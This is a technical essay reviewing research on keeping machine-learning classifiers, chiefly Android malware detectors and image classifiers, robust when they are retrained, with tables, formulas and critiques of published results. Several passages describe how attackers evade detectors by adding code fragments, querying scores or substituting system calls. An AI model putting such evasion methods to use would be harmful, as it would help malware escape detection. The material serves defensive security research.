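Retraining on all the data takes a lot of computation when hundreds of thousands of new malware samples appear each day. *Continual learning* updates a model mainly on new data, using methods such as replaying a few stored samples or penalising changes to important weights to help preserve what it learned before. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) measured how often such updates cause negative flips.

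The experiments used two time-ordered datasets of Android apps, ELSA (2017–2019) and TESSERACT (2014–2018), and updated the detectors every three months. The table gives the average share of current and earlier malware that the previous version detected but the updated version missed. Drebin and APIGraph are two ways of turning an app into a list of features.

| Detector and data | Update on all data so far | Update on new data only | Five continual-learning methods |
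|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ELSA, Drebin | 1.16% | 3.17% | 1.48–3.46% |
| Neural network, TESSERACT, Drebin | 0.54% | 2.92% | 1.87–2.93% |
| Linear SVM, ELSA, Drebin | 2.38% | 6.13% | 2.92–6.16% |
| Linear SVM, ELSA, APIGraph | 2.06% | 6.36% | 3.65–6.44% |
| Convolutional network, ELSA, code sequences | 2.91% | 7.08% | – |

Ghiani and colleagues write that up to 3% to 6% of previously detected malware escapes after an update. However, their formula divides by all the malware in the test set, including samples that the old version already missed. The neural network with 3.46% flips had a detection rate of about 83%, so roughly 4.1% of the malware that the old version had detected escaped after the update.

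Keeping the old data reduced the flips considerably but did not eliminate them. When Ghiani and colleagues tested on current and future samples instead of old malware, updating the neural network on new data alone still caused 3.08% flips on ELSA and 2.09% on TESSERACT.

Flips were rarer among harmless apps, at 0.48% for the neural network updated on new ELSA data alone. But ELSA contains nine harmless apps for every malicious one, so new false alarms probably somewhat outnumbered newly missed malware samples.

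The third dataset, AZ-Class, has no time order. The detector had to distinguish up to 100 malware families, learning ten new ones at each update. Average flip rates for the continual-learning methods ranged from 5.21% to 18.94%, but a flip here means assigning malware to the wrong family, not labeling it harmless.

Average accuracy hides these losses, because the net loss of accuracy is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. Ghiani and colleagues use this identity to separate flips from *forgetting*, the net loss of accuracy on earlier data. (They measure forgetting against the best earlier version, so the identity applies to forgetting only if that version was also the most recent.) In Krisiloff's experiment, accuracy rose by 0.23 percentage points despite 0.12% negative flips, so the new model must have corrected the old model's errors on about 0.35% of the files.

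All these samples were unmodified, so the boundary moved past the samples themselves. The figures don't include samples that the new version still detects but an attacker could now disguise. Ghiani and colleagues tested positive-congruent training as a remedy for the flips but did not attack the detectors.

### A one-sided box

The usual ε-box poorly describes what a malware author can do. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) notes that nobody looks at a program's binary code the way they look at a picture, so an attacker has no reason to keep the change small. The program only has to keep working, so attackers mostly add content, as with the malicious PDF files described earlier.

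Many Android detectors represent an app by a list of zeros and ones. Each entry records whether the app has a particular feature, such as permission to send text messages. If the attacker can only add features, the reachable points are

$$A(x) = \{x' \in \{0,1\}^d : x'_i \ge x_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

These are the corners of a one-sided box, where a feature that is present stays at 1 and an absent one can go from 0 to 1. The sample is safe if the detector flags every corner. A curved boundary may still cut through the inside of the box without creating an adversarial example, because the points between the corners do not correspond to any app.

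For a linear detector with score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where a positive score means malware, adding feature $i$ changes the score by $w_i$. Only features with negative weights can lower it, so the lowest reachable score is

$$\min_{x' \in A(x)} s(x') = s(x) - \sum_{x_i = 0,\; w_i < 0} |w_i|.$$

Suppose a malicious app has a score of 1.5. It lacks an advertising library with weight −0.6, a game engine with weight −0.7 and a camera permission with weight 0.5. The attacker adds only the first two, which lowers the score to 0.2. The detector still flags the app, so the sample is safe. An update then changes the two negative weights to −0.8 and −0.9 and leaves everything else alone. The original app still scores 1.5, so the result of a test on the unmodified app would not change. But the same additions now lower the score to −0.2, so the sample has become vulnerable.

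Real attackers cannot reach every corner of the box, because adding a piece of code may add several features at once, including some that raise the score. A proof that no corner evades detection therefore also holds for real attackers, but a corner that does evade detection may not correspond to an app that anyone can build.

### Attacking every monthly version

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested how well updated detectors resist additions. They used 224,965 apps uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2024. They trained each detector on the first year and updated it monthly with the correct labels of 400 new apps, usually the ones it was least certain about. After six months of tuning, they attacked each monthly version over the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. They did not add the attacked apps to the training data in this test.

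The attacker could add up to 100 code fragments taken from harmless apps. Herzog and colleagues calculated the effect of each fragment from a precomputed list of the features it adds. The table covers three of their five attacks. The first adds fragments at random. The second tries random fragments but keeps only those that lower the detector's score. The third uses full knowledge of the model to choose the most damaging fragment at each step. The evasion rates are averages over the 30 months and include only malware that the current version of the detector caught before the attack.

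| Detector | Random | Score queries | Full knowledge | F1 without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear SVM) | 66.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.5% |
| Random forest | 78.7% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 38.3% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 49.5% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 37.5% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 49.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 43.6% |
| RAMDA (built to resist additions) | 12.2% | 36.5% | 64.4% | 36.3% |
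| MalSets without its constraint | 46.9% | 71.0% | 96.5% | 48.1% |
| MonoGBT (constrained trees) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23.9% |
| MalSets | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38.4% |

An average of 100.0% means that practically every monthly version was open to attack, so frequent updates alone did not protect these detectors. They also had almost no safe malware that an update could make vulnerable. In contrast, about a third of the malware that RAMDA detected withstood the strongest attack. Each version was tested on that month's new malware, so the averages do not show how many samples went from safe to vulnerable between versions. Measuring that would require testing the same samples against successive versions under attack.

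In another test, the attacked apps replaced the originals in the pool from which the detector received its monthly labels, so it could learn from the attacks. Evasion by the attacker with full knowledge fell sharply, to 26.0% for DRMD and 55.4% for DeepDrebin, but stayed at 100.0% for the linear SVM.

### Scores that never fall when features are added

The detectors with zero evasion are *monotone*, meaning that adding a feature never lowers the score. A linear detector is monotone if it has no negative weights. In an ordinary neural network, the first layer sums the contributions of all the features present, so harmless features can cancel malicious ones.

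MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues designed, takes maxima instead of sums. It turns each feature string $s$ of an app $S$ into a list of numbers $\phi_j(s)$, keeps the largest value in each position, and combines these values with non-negative weights:

$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad f(S) = \sum_j w_j r_j(S) + b, \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Adding strings to $S$ cannot reduce any of the maxima, and because the weights are non-negative, a larger maximum cannot lower the score. Without this restriction on the final weights, the strongest attack still succeeded 96.5% of the time even with the maxima, because the attacker could raise a value that counted as evidence of harmlessness. Replacing the maxima with sums preserves the guarantee, because the numbers $\phi_j(s)$ are never negative and so adding strings cannot lower their sums. When Herzog and colleagues used sums with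 non-negative weights, evasion stayed at 0%, but F1 on unmodified apps was 36.3% instead of 38.4%.

The guarantee survives retraining if the new version obeys the same constraint. Write $f'$ for the new score and suppose that the new version detects the original sample $x$, so $f'(x) > 0$. For any version $x'$ with added features,

$$f'(x') \ge f'(x) > 0.$$

This argument does not involve the old model, so it holds for an update of any size. The worst point of the one-sided box is the sample itself, so its worst-case margin equals its ordinary margin. An update can therefore make a safe sample vulnerable only if the new version misses the unmodified sample. An owner can find every newly vulnerable sample in stored malware by running the new version on it, but this check cannot find them all for the linear detector in the example above. Monotonicity does not prevent these ordinary negative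 flips, and Herzog and colleagues did not count them.

The features must also be monotone. Gimenez and colleagues give the counterexample of a histogram that records each character's share of a program's readable text. If a suspicious character accounts for 30 of 100 characters, adding 100 other characters lowers its share from 30% to 15%, although the attacker has removed nothing. An update that switches from counts to proportions could therefore break the guarantee even if the classifier remained monotone.

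Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that every robust detector is monotone after a suitable change of features. This holds for the yes-or-no decision, but not necessarily for the score. If the detector flags everything above 0.5, an addition can lower the score from 0.9 to 0.8 without changing the decision.

### The price and the remaining attacks

A monotone detector cannot treat any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one, the harmless app must score at least as high. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector can use only 10,000 selected features, but 3% when it can use every feature string, as MalSets does.

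The constraint reduced MalSets' F1 score on unmodified apps from 48.1% to 38.4%, a relative loss of about 20%. F1 fell further for other designs, from 38.1% to 23.9% for boosted decision trees and from 37.5% to 13.1% for DeepDrebin. These figures matter when interpreting a zero evasion rate, because attackers don't need to modify malware that a detector already misses. Under the strongest attack, however, MalSets kept its F1 of 38.4%, while RAMDA's fell to 15.2%.

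Herzog and colleagues left removal and obfuscation (disguising code so that the detector cannot read its features) out of scope. They say that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to the removal of harmless features, but this does not follow, because removing a feature can lower a monotone detector's score unless that feature contributed nothing to it. Gimenez and colleagues describe another problem, in which an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, lowering one count and raising another. A detector that counts both calls together would be unaffected, but its designer has to know about the substitution in advance.

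Removing some features requires a program's source code. The assumption that attackers only add features therefore fits a criminal who bought finished malware better than the developer who wrote it, but developers are the ones who revise their code until scanners miss it. Monotonicity also does not protect against an attacker who corrupts the training data, for example by planting malicious features in harmless apps. If a detector learns from new samples every month, such corruption could affect the next version before anyone tries to evade it.

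## Experiments on training an update to keep old samples safe

An owner who retrains a model usually still has the old one and can use it in training. The training program runs both models on each sample and adds a penalty where their scores differ. Researchers have tried this on ordinary and robust image classifiers and on malware detectors.

### A penalty for departing from the old model

Distillation trains one network to imitate another's scores, including its mistakes. Yan and colleagues designed *positive-congruent training* to put most of the weight on samples that the old model classified correctly. Write $z(x)$ for the new model's list of scores and $z^{\text{old}}(x)$ for the old model's. The loss for one training sample is

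$$L(x,y) + \lambda\big(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf 1[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x) = y]\big)\,\tfrac12\|z(x) - z^{\text{old}}(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $L$ is the usual cross-entropy, λ sets the strength of the penalty, α is a weight on every sample and β is an extra weight on those the old model got right.

Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet. The first network had an error rate of 30.24%. The table gives the results for the second, with λ = 1.

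| α | β | Error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

The best setting removed more than 60% of the flips and lowered accuracy by 0.18 points. Training the new network to imitate only the old one's correct answers (α = 0) did little to reduce flips. Yan and colleagues explain that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the samples. Replacing the old and new networks with averages of 16 networks each reduced flips further, to 1.70%, without lowering accuracy, but it takes 16 times the computation.

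The penalty helped less when the update changed more. When a ResNet-50 replaced the ResNet-18, the penalty reduced flips from 4.89% to 2.92% and raised the error rate from 25.85% to 26.53%. When the update doubled the number of classes from 500 to 1,000, the penalty reduced flips only from 8.05% to 7.37%.

### Moving the penalty into the box

This penalty compares the two models only at the sample itself, not elsewhere in the ε-box. Angioni and colleagues first tried to fix this with an adversarial version of positive-congruent training, which evaluates the same loss at the worst point an attack finds in the box.

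They then designed *robustness-congruent adversarial training*, which involves a third network. This *source model* is the replacement that the owner would otherwise have deployed as it is. For each sample, the loss is the largest value in the box of

$$\gamma L(x',y) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|z(x') - z^{\text{src}}(x')\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbf 1[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x') = y]\,\|z(x') - z^{\text{old}}(x')\|_2^2,$$

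with α + β + γ = 1. The first term rewards correct answers under attack, the second preserves what the source model has learned, and the third preserves the old model's behaviour where it was right. Angioni and colleagues tried four settings, in which γ was only 0.05 or 0.10, so imitation made up most of the loss. Training on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. Copy the source model's weights into the new model.
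2. For each training image, start at a random point of the box and take one fast gradient sign step that raises the total loss.
3. Run the old model at the resulting point, and drop the third term if it gives the wrong class.
4. Adjust the new model's weights to lower the loss at that point, leaving the other two models fixed.
5. Go through the images 12 times, in batches of 500.

They repeated this for each setting of α and β and kept the one with the fewest ordinary and robustness flips on 10,000 held-out images.

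The old model's answer at one attacked point decides whether the third term applies, but a correct answer there does not show that the old model was correct throughout the sample's box. For example, the old model might fail only near (0.6, 0.6) while the attack on the new model ends at (0.4, 0.4). The third term then applies even though the sample was already vulnerable. A safe sample is never mistaken for a vulnerable one, because the old model classifies every point in its box correctly.

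When the source model and the old model disagree, the new model has to compromise. Suppose there are two classes, and at the attacked point the source model's logit margin is −0.3 and the old model's is 0.6. If we ignore the small first term, the loss is lowest at the weighted average

$$\frac{-0.3\alpha + 0.6\beta}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4 this is 0.1, so the point becomes correctly classified. With α = 0.75 and β = 0.2 it is −0.11, and the adversarial example remains.

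In principle, matching the old and new models' scores throughout the box could guarantee safety. If half the squared distance between their scores is at most $q$ everywhere in the box, the logit margin falls by at most $2\sqrt q$, so a sample whose old worst-case margin exceeds $2\sqrt q$ stays safe. For $q = 0.04$, this threshold is 0.4. The training does not provide this guarantee, because a single gradient step does not find the largest distance in the box and the training covers only the boxes of training images.

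### Ten updates of robust classifiers

Angioni and colleagues tested the three methods on the ten CIFAR-10 replacements described earlier, with ε = 8/255. In each case they fine-tuned the newer model and compared the result with plain replacement, which deploys the newer model unchanged. The middle columns give robustness negative flips as a share of the 2,000 test images.

| Replacement | Plain | Positive-congruent | Its adversarial version | Robustness-congruent | Robust error, plain → robustness-congruent |
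|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 → M5 | 6.30% | 26.10% | 10.95% | 6.00% | 40.65% → 40.45% |
| M4 → M5 | 5.45% | 32.35% | 9.60% | 5.60% | 40.65% → 41.55% |
| M1 → M5 | 5.40% | 14.40% | 8.80% | 4.55% | 40.65% → 40.50% |
| M3 → M4 | 5.35% | 12.45% | 7.80% | 4.60% | 40.90% → 40.90% |
| M2 → M5 | 5.25% | 40.35% | 8.35% | 4.85% | 40.65% → 40.45% |
| M2 → M3 | 5.15% | 7.70% | 3.15% | 5.05% | 41.55% → 41.90% |
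| M5 → M7 | 4.95% | 7.55% | 6.75% | 4.65% | 36.70% → 36.50% |
| M3 → M7 | 4.15% | 6.25% | 4.75% | 4.35% | 36.70% → 37.55% |
| M6 → M7 | 4.00% | 8.25% | 6.95% | 5.00% | 36.70% → 37.80% |
| M1 → M7 | 3.25% | 4.30% | 3.70% | 2.80% | 36.70% → 37.15% |

Positive-congruent training cut ordinary negative flips by 1.58 percentage points on average, as intended, but it raised robust error by 15.14 points and robustness flips by 11.05. In the worst case, M2 → M5, ordinary errors fell from 12.89% to 5.35% and ordinary flips from 3.27% to 1.12%, so testing only unaltered images would have shown an improvement. Yet 40.35% of all the images became vulnerable, which is 72% of those that had withstood the attack on M2.

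Moving the penalty to attacked points made the increase in robustness flips smaller, but the adversarial version of positive-congruent training still raised them by 2.16 points on average. Robustness-congruent training lowered them by 0.18 points, with fewer flips than plain replacement in seven of the ten updates. It raised robust error by 0.29 points, but improved accuracy on unaltered images by 1.62 points and reduced ordinary flips by 1.00 point.

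### Is the gain larger than chance?

On 2,000 images, a gain of 0.18 points is fewer than four images per update. Angioni and colleagues estimated the sampling error by recalculating their results on random resamples of the test images. For robustness flips, the error was about 0.5 points, which they call negligible. It is negligible compared with the 11.05 points of positive-congruent training, but it is almost three times the gain of their own method.

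Comparing two methods on the same images cancels part of this error, and averaging over ten updates reduces it further. Across the ten updates, the change in flips ranged from a reduction of 0.85 points to an increase of 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.53. Even if the updates were independent, the average would have a standard error of 0.17, about as large as the gain itself. They are not, because they share the test images and eight of them end in either M5 or M7. If each update were equally likely to succeed or fail, independently of the others, at least seven of the ten would succeed 17% of the time.

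The CIFAR-10 results are therefore compatible with no average effect on robustness flips. The most encouraging case is M3 → M4, where flips fell from 107 images to 92 while robust error stayed the same. The experiment also has no control that fine-tunes the newer model in the same way with β = 0, so we can't tell how much of any change comes from the old-model term and how much from the extra training.

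The results on ImageNet are better. Angioni and colleagues tested four updates with ε = 4/255 on 5,000 test images. Robustness-congruent training reduced flips in all four, from 2.88% to 2.00%, from 2.14% to 1.62%, from 2.20% to 1.82% and from 2.54% to 2.06%. The average reduction is 0.57 points, or about 28 images per update. The paper reports an average of 0.66, which does not match its individual results. The sampling error of a single figure at these rates is about 0.2 points, so chance is a less likely explanation.

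But robust error also fell, by 1.41 points on average, and models that are more robust overall tend to have fewer flips. The fine-tuning used 36,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, which the networks had probably not seen in training, so the new data may account for part of the gain. The adversarial version of positive-congruent training had even fewer flips in two of the four updates.

Angioni and colleagues also applied the method to four successive updates, each starting from the model the previous one produced. The flip rates were 1.96%, 1.58%, 1.66% and 2.02%. Any image that withstood the attack on the first model but not on the last must have flipped in at least one update, so at most 7.22% of the images, the sum of the four rates, were lost over the whole sequence. The rate stayed near or below 2% in each update, but such small losses can accumulate.

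### The consistency theorem

Angioni and colleagues also proved that a limit on flips need not spoil learning. Their theorem concerns a training program that chooses the model with the lowest robust error on $n$ training samples, subject to a limit on its robust error on the $n_0$ samples that were safe under the old model. Suppose that, with high probability, the measured and true robust errors differ by at most $B(n)$ for all candidate models at once, and that $B(n)$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Let κ be the share of old safe samples that the owner is willing to lose, and set the limit on the training samples to $\kappa + B(n_0)$. Then, again with high probability:

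- the chosen model's true robust error is at most $2B(n)$ above that of the best model that meets the owner's limit
- the true share of old safe samples that become vulnerable is at most $\kappa + 2B(n_0)$.

The second part holds because the measured share is at most $\kappa + B(n_0)$ and the true share is at most $B(n_0)$ higher. For the first part, the best permitted model also satisfies the limit on the training samples, so the chosen model's measured error is no higher than that model's. Each model's true and measured errors differ by at most $B(n)$, so the chosen model's true error is at most $2B(n)$ above the best permitted model's. Statisticians call such a procedure *consistent* because it approaches the right answer as the data grow.

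This result is informative for a network of realistic size only if $B$ is small. The crudest bound, which counts every possible setting of the weights, gives a $B$ of about 58 for 12 million 32-bit weights and 40,000 samples. That is too large to be useful, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Tighter bounds exist, but Angioni and colleagues don't calculate $B$ for their networks.

The theorem also assumes that the old model is independent of the training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the fine-tuning images came from the standard training set, which the old models had presumably been trained on too. An old model is right more often on images it has seen, so the samples that count as safe in training are not typical of new safe samples. The ImageNet experiments come closer to satisfying the assumption, because the fine-tuning images came from a different set. Angioni and colleagues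 say more complicated mathematics could remove the assumption.

In practice, training replaces the limit with a penalty. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an earlier method that also starts from a limit on negative flips and relaxes it into distillation. Angioni and colleagues treat the two forms as equivalent, but they need not be when the choice of models is not convex. Suppose there are only three candidates:

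| Model | Robust error | Old safe samples lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 6% |
| B | 13% | 2% |
| C | 14% | 0% |

If the owner accepts a loss of at most 2%, B is the best choice. If the owner instead sets a penalty of μ per lost sample, B beats A only if μ is above 0.75 and beats C only if μ is below 0.5, so no value of μ makes B the best choice.

The penalty also rises with score changes that don't reduce safety. Suppose the old model's scores at some point are 1.0 for the true class and 0.8 for its rival. A new model with scores of 3.0 and 0.5 is much safer there, but half the squared distance between the old and new scores is 2.045. A second new model, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9, misclassifies the point, but half the squared distance is only 0.025. Score matching therefore favours the second model, while the theorem's limit would reject it and accept the first. The cross-entropy term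 favours the first, but it had at most a tenth of the weight.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would limit only the average flip rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a thousand out of a million safe samples would become vulnerable, and the theorem gives no way to tell which ones. An attacker can search for them and use only those. An owner who needs a particular sample to stay safe has to check that sample on the new model.

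### Pushing the boundary away from the nearest samples

Xu and colleagues took a different approach that needs no old model. Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, adds a cost to the ordinary loss that depends directly on each sample's boundary distance $R$:

$$h(R) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{a}\,e^{-aR} & \text{if } R < r_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The loss falls as the boundary moves away from a sample, and it falls fastest when the sample is close to the boundary. So a weight change that moves the boundary away from a near sample and the same distance towards a farther one lowers the total loss. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights from the same quantities as the boundary-speed formula.

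An exact search for the nearest boundary point has to consider every rival class, which is too slow for training. Xu and colleagues replaced the highest rival score with a smooth approximation that is never lower. The approximate boundary is therefore never farther from the sample than the true one, so pushing it outwards leaves a little extra margin.

The CIFAR-10 experiments use $a = 3$ and $r_0 = 16/255$. These values give near samples only mild priority, since the weight on moving the boundary away from a sample, $e^{-aR}$, falls from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the cut-off. The cut-off may matter more for keeping safe samples safe, because a sample starts to count once the boundary comes within 16/255 of it, well before the boundary enters a box of 8/255.

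In a test on a naturally trained network, one step of the method moved the decision boundary closer to 15.3% of the samples within 4/255 of it, about half the 29.2% for one step of adversarial training.

The next table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method's network classified correctly under AutoAttack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness.

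| Method | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| Xu and colleagues | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

At 8/255, the method's robust accuracy was only 0.41 points higher than that of TRADES, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 2.63 points higher. With additional artificial images, its robust accuracy at 8/255 reached 63.89%. These results were strong in 2023, but newer models have since passed 70%. Xu and colleagues did not compare successive models sample by sample, so it is unknown whether the method reduces robustness flips when an owner retrains.

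### Fewer flips in malware detectors, and the price

Positive-congruent training has worked better on malware detectors, but researchers have tested it there only on unmodified apps. Ghiani and colleagues added its penalty to the Android detectors described earlier. The table covers the detectors updated only on new data. Recall is the share of malware that a detector catches.

| Detector and test data | Flips of malware | Recall | F1 |
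|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ELSA, past and current apps | 3.17% → 1.05% | 84.0% → 83.7% | 84.5% → 86.5% |
| Neural network, TESSERACT, past and current apps | 2.92% → 1.75% | 84.9% → 81.3% | 88.8% → 88.0% |
| Neural network, TESSERACT, current and future apps | 2.09% → 0.76% | 70.8% → 61.9% | 75.1% → 70.7% |
| Convolutional network, ELSA, past and current apps | 7.08% → 3.35% | 76.3% → 63.9% | 79.2% → 74.3% |

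On ELSA, the penalty did about as well as retraining the neural network on all the data so far, which left a flip rate of 1.16%. It also helped linear detectors, in one case reducing flips from 6.44% to 1.87%. Telling malware families apart was harder, and flips fell from 9.76% to 7.42% for one continual-learning method and hardly at all for another.

The penalty can reduce flips partly by making the detector slow to learn. A detector that catches less malware has fewer correct detections to lose at the next update. With the penalty, the convolutional network missed about 36% of all malware instead of 24%. That 12-point increase is much larger than the 3.7-point reduction in flips per update. If we adjust for the missed malware by dividing the flip rate by recall, the rate falls from about 9.3% to 5.2%, a reduction of 43% rather than the 53% in the raw figures. Ghiani and colleagues recommend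 the penalty where the return of an old threat would be especially harmful, and suggest that ordinary updating may be enough where malware goes out of date quickly.

We can't assume that these detectors also resist disguised malware better, because the same penalty reduced ordinary flips on CIFAR-10 but destroyed robustness there. Monotone detectors are an exception, since preventing ordinary flips would be enough to keep malware safe against added features. Ghiani and colleagues did not test the penalty on monotone detectors.

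### Methods since 2025

Robustness-congruent training still appears to be the only published method that penalises the loss of robustness on individual samples when one model replaces another. Newer methods for robust updates are mostly designed to preserve average robustness while the task or the attacks change.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied fine-tuning a model each time a new type of attack appears. Simple fine-tuning weakened the model against earlier attacks. They proved that the gap between a model's robustness to two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the model's scores, and they added a penalty on that movement. The penalty improved robust accuracy in experiments with more than 100 combinations of attacks. It makes scores steadier within a box but does not take into account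 which samples the old model protected.

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, found that learning new classes destroys the flat loss typical of robust models, which changes little as the input moves within its neighbourhood. Their method tries to preserve this flatness and was more robust than the alternatives they tested. *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) reports that adversarial training made continual learners more robust to attacks but also made them forget more of what they had known about unaltered samples. An update that protects more boxes could therefore cause more ordinary negative flips.
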